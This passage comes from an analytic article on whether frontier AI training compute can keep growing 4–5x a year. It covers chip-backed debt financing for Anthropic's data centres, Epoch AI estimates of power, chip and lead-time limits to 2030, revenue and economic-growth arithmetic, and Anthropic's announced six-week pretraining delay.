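At B's interest rate, the A2 debt would cost about $660 million more a year. The guarantee saves at most that much, because A2 lenders are also repaid before B lenders. The B loans also show that some investors were willing to rely on Anthropic and the resale value of the chips alone.

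Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites, with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent them for Anthropic's use, and Google has agreed to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The debt for one site, Lake Mariner in New York, still carries 7.75% interest, which suggests that lenders see a serious risk.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The evidence for this is good for projects costing tens of billions of dollars, but weaker for larger ones. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion to build and equip a one-gigawatt data centre, that would cost about $760 billion, 15 times the debt in the case study. The guarantees come from suppliers that profit from the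 sales and can back only a limited amount. Borrowing lets Anthropic build before it has the money, but it must make the payments from later revenue or new investment.

### Power, chips and construction time

Money can't buy chips or electricity that nobody produces. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, from August 2024, estimated the largest training run that each physical constraint would allow by 2030:

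| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| AI chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays in passing data between chips | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

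Taking the constraints together, Epoch AI judged that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. Growth of 4x a year from the largest models of 2024 would produce a run of that size, so the trend could just about continue until then. Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit, followed by chips.

Such a run would take 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, whose cluster needed 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed per unit of compute by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or almost 6 gigawatts.

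Supply has since grown fast enough to make that projection look reachable. Epoch AI thought a run of this size would require almost 20 million H100-equivalents, and that one developer could get that many only if world capacity reached about 100 million. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million in total by the end of 2025. If that total grows 2.5x a year, it will pass 100 million in late 2027. OpenAI expects its data centres to reach at least 10 gigawatts that year, well above the 6 gigawatts the run would need.

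Starting from Grok 4, training compute would have to grow only about 3x a year to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP at the end of 2030. Growth of 4x a year would give about 10^30, and growth of 5x about 3 × 10^30, which is more than the top of Epoch AI's range for power. The physical limits therefore leave room for rapid growth until 2030, but probably not for 5x a year. The later *AI in 2030* report makes a slightly more optimistic projection than the 2024 one, with the largest models of 2030 using 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025 (5 × 10^29 FLOP if the largest in 2025 was Grok 4), on clusters costing about $200 billion.

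Growth in AI chip production could slow after 2027. Dean explains that AI chips used at most 3% of the output of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023, so production could grow quickly by taking capacity from phones and other products. Until 2027, he expected high-speed memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processor, to limit growth to 1.65x a year. After that, he expected AI chips to take up so much of the lines that the supply of silicon wafers would limit growth to about 1.25x a year. With chips improving 1.35x a year, the computing power produced would then grow only 1.7x a year.

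Large projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, published in September 2025, gives typical delays for each level of investment:

| Investment in compute | What the developer needs | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Purchased chips | About six months |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1–2 years |
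| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion in compute at once, because they don't know whether it will make money. They pay for one expansion, wait to see what the resulting models earn and then decide on the next. Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to this wait, so growth slows. When Epoch AI made its projection, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the longer waits to delay this until around 2035.

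The mechanism is plausible, but investors have not waited as long as it assumes. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, faster than the 2.2x growth in that calculation, and the lenders behind Anthropic's data centres committed money before construction began. Builders can also work faster, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. But Epoch AI now estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre usually takes about two years to build, so most projects opening in 2028 should already be visible. The largest known one, Meta's Hyperion, should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every seven months from today's 1.5 million, it would be about 6 million by then. A larger site could still appear, and developers can combine several, but growth in single-site capacity looks likely to slow.

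### If AI pays for its own growth

One objection is that the spending limit can rise, because developers can earn more from more capable models and then afford larger runs. If revenue grows 3.4x a year, a developer can pay for 5x annual growth in training compute without spending a larger share of its revenue on it. OpenAI's revenue has grown 3.4x a year since it reached $1 billion a year, according to Epoch AI, while Anthropic's grew 10x a year at first and 7x a year from July 2025.

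By May 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, about five times its level five months earlier. Demand doesn't seem to be the constraint for now. *The Epoch Brief* estimates that demand for tokens is growing about 10x a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips can produce is growing only 3x to 4x.

Revenue growth has a limit too. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion at an annual rate. If that grew 3.4x a year, it would reach about $9 trillion in four years, more than a quarter of today's US GDP. Revenue can support the trend for several more years only if AI takes over a substantial part of the work people now do. Epoch AI considered this possible in a 2024 report. Employers worldwide pay about $60 trillion a year for labour, so investing trillions to capture part of that could be worthwhile.

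AI could also make the economy itself grow faster. The same report notes that standard economic models predict growth at ten or more times today's rate if AI replaces most or all human labour. But even this would not be enough to sustain the trend. If spending on training stays at a constant share of output, then

growth in training compute = growth in price-performance × growth in output

With output growing 30% a year, ten times a typical rate of 3%, training compute would grow 1.49 × 1.3, or about 1.9x a year. For compute to grow 5x, output would have to grow 3.4x a year. Carey made the same point about the faster 2018 trend, which he thought could last much more than a decade only if output grew tenfold or more each year. AI might also speed up chip design, but with 30% economic growth, price-performance would have to improve 3.8x a year to keep compute growing 5x. Economic growth from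 AI could therefore raise the limit considerably and delay the slowdown, but could not prevent the slowdown unless output grew far faster than 30% a year.

A limit on spending wouldn't completely stop compute from growing. If companies spent the same amount on chips every year, they would still get better chips each year and add them to the ones already running.

### Slowing down by choice

A developer can also delay training that it can afford. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research. Affordability doesn't explain the delay, because Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter had more than covered its computing bill.

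A six-week delay has little direct effect on the trend. At growth of 5x a year, a run that starts six weeks late is about 17% below the trend for its new start date. A single delay doesn't change the growth rate afterwards, but if a developer that normally started a new model every 12 months added six weeks each time, its growth would fall from 5x to about 4.2x a year. Competitors that didn't wait could still set new records.

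Longer pauses, or limits agreed by several companies or governments, could have a much larger effect. *AI in 2030* named tight regulation as one of the most credible reasons growth might depart from its trend, along with a change in investors' mood and shortages of chips or energy. If the size of the largest known training run stops growing, outsiders will need to know why before treating that as evidence that developers have run out of money.
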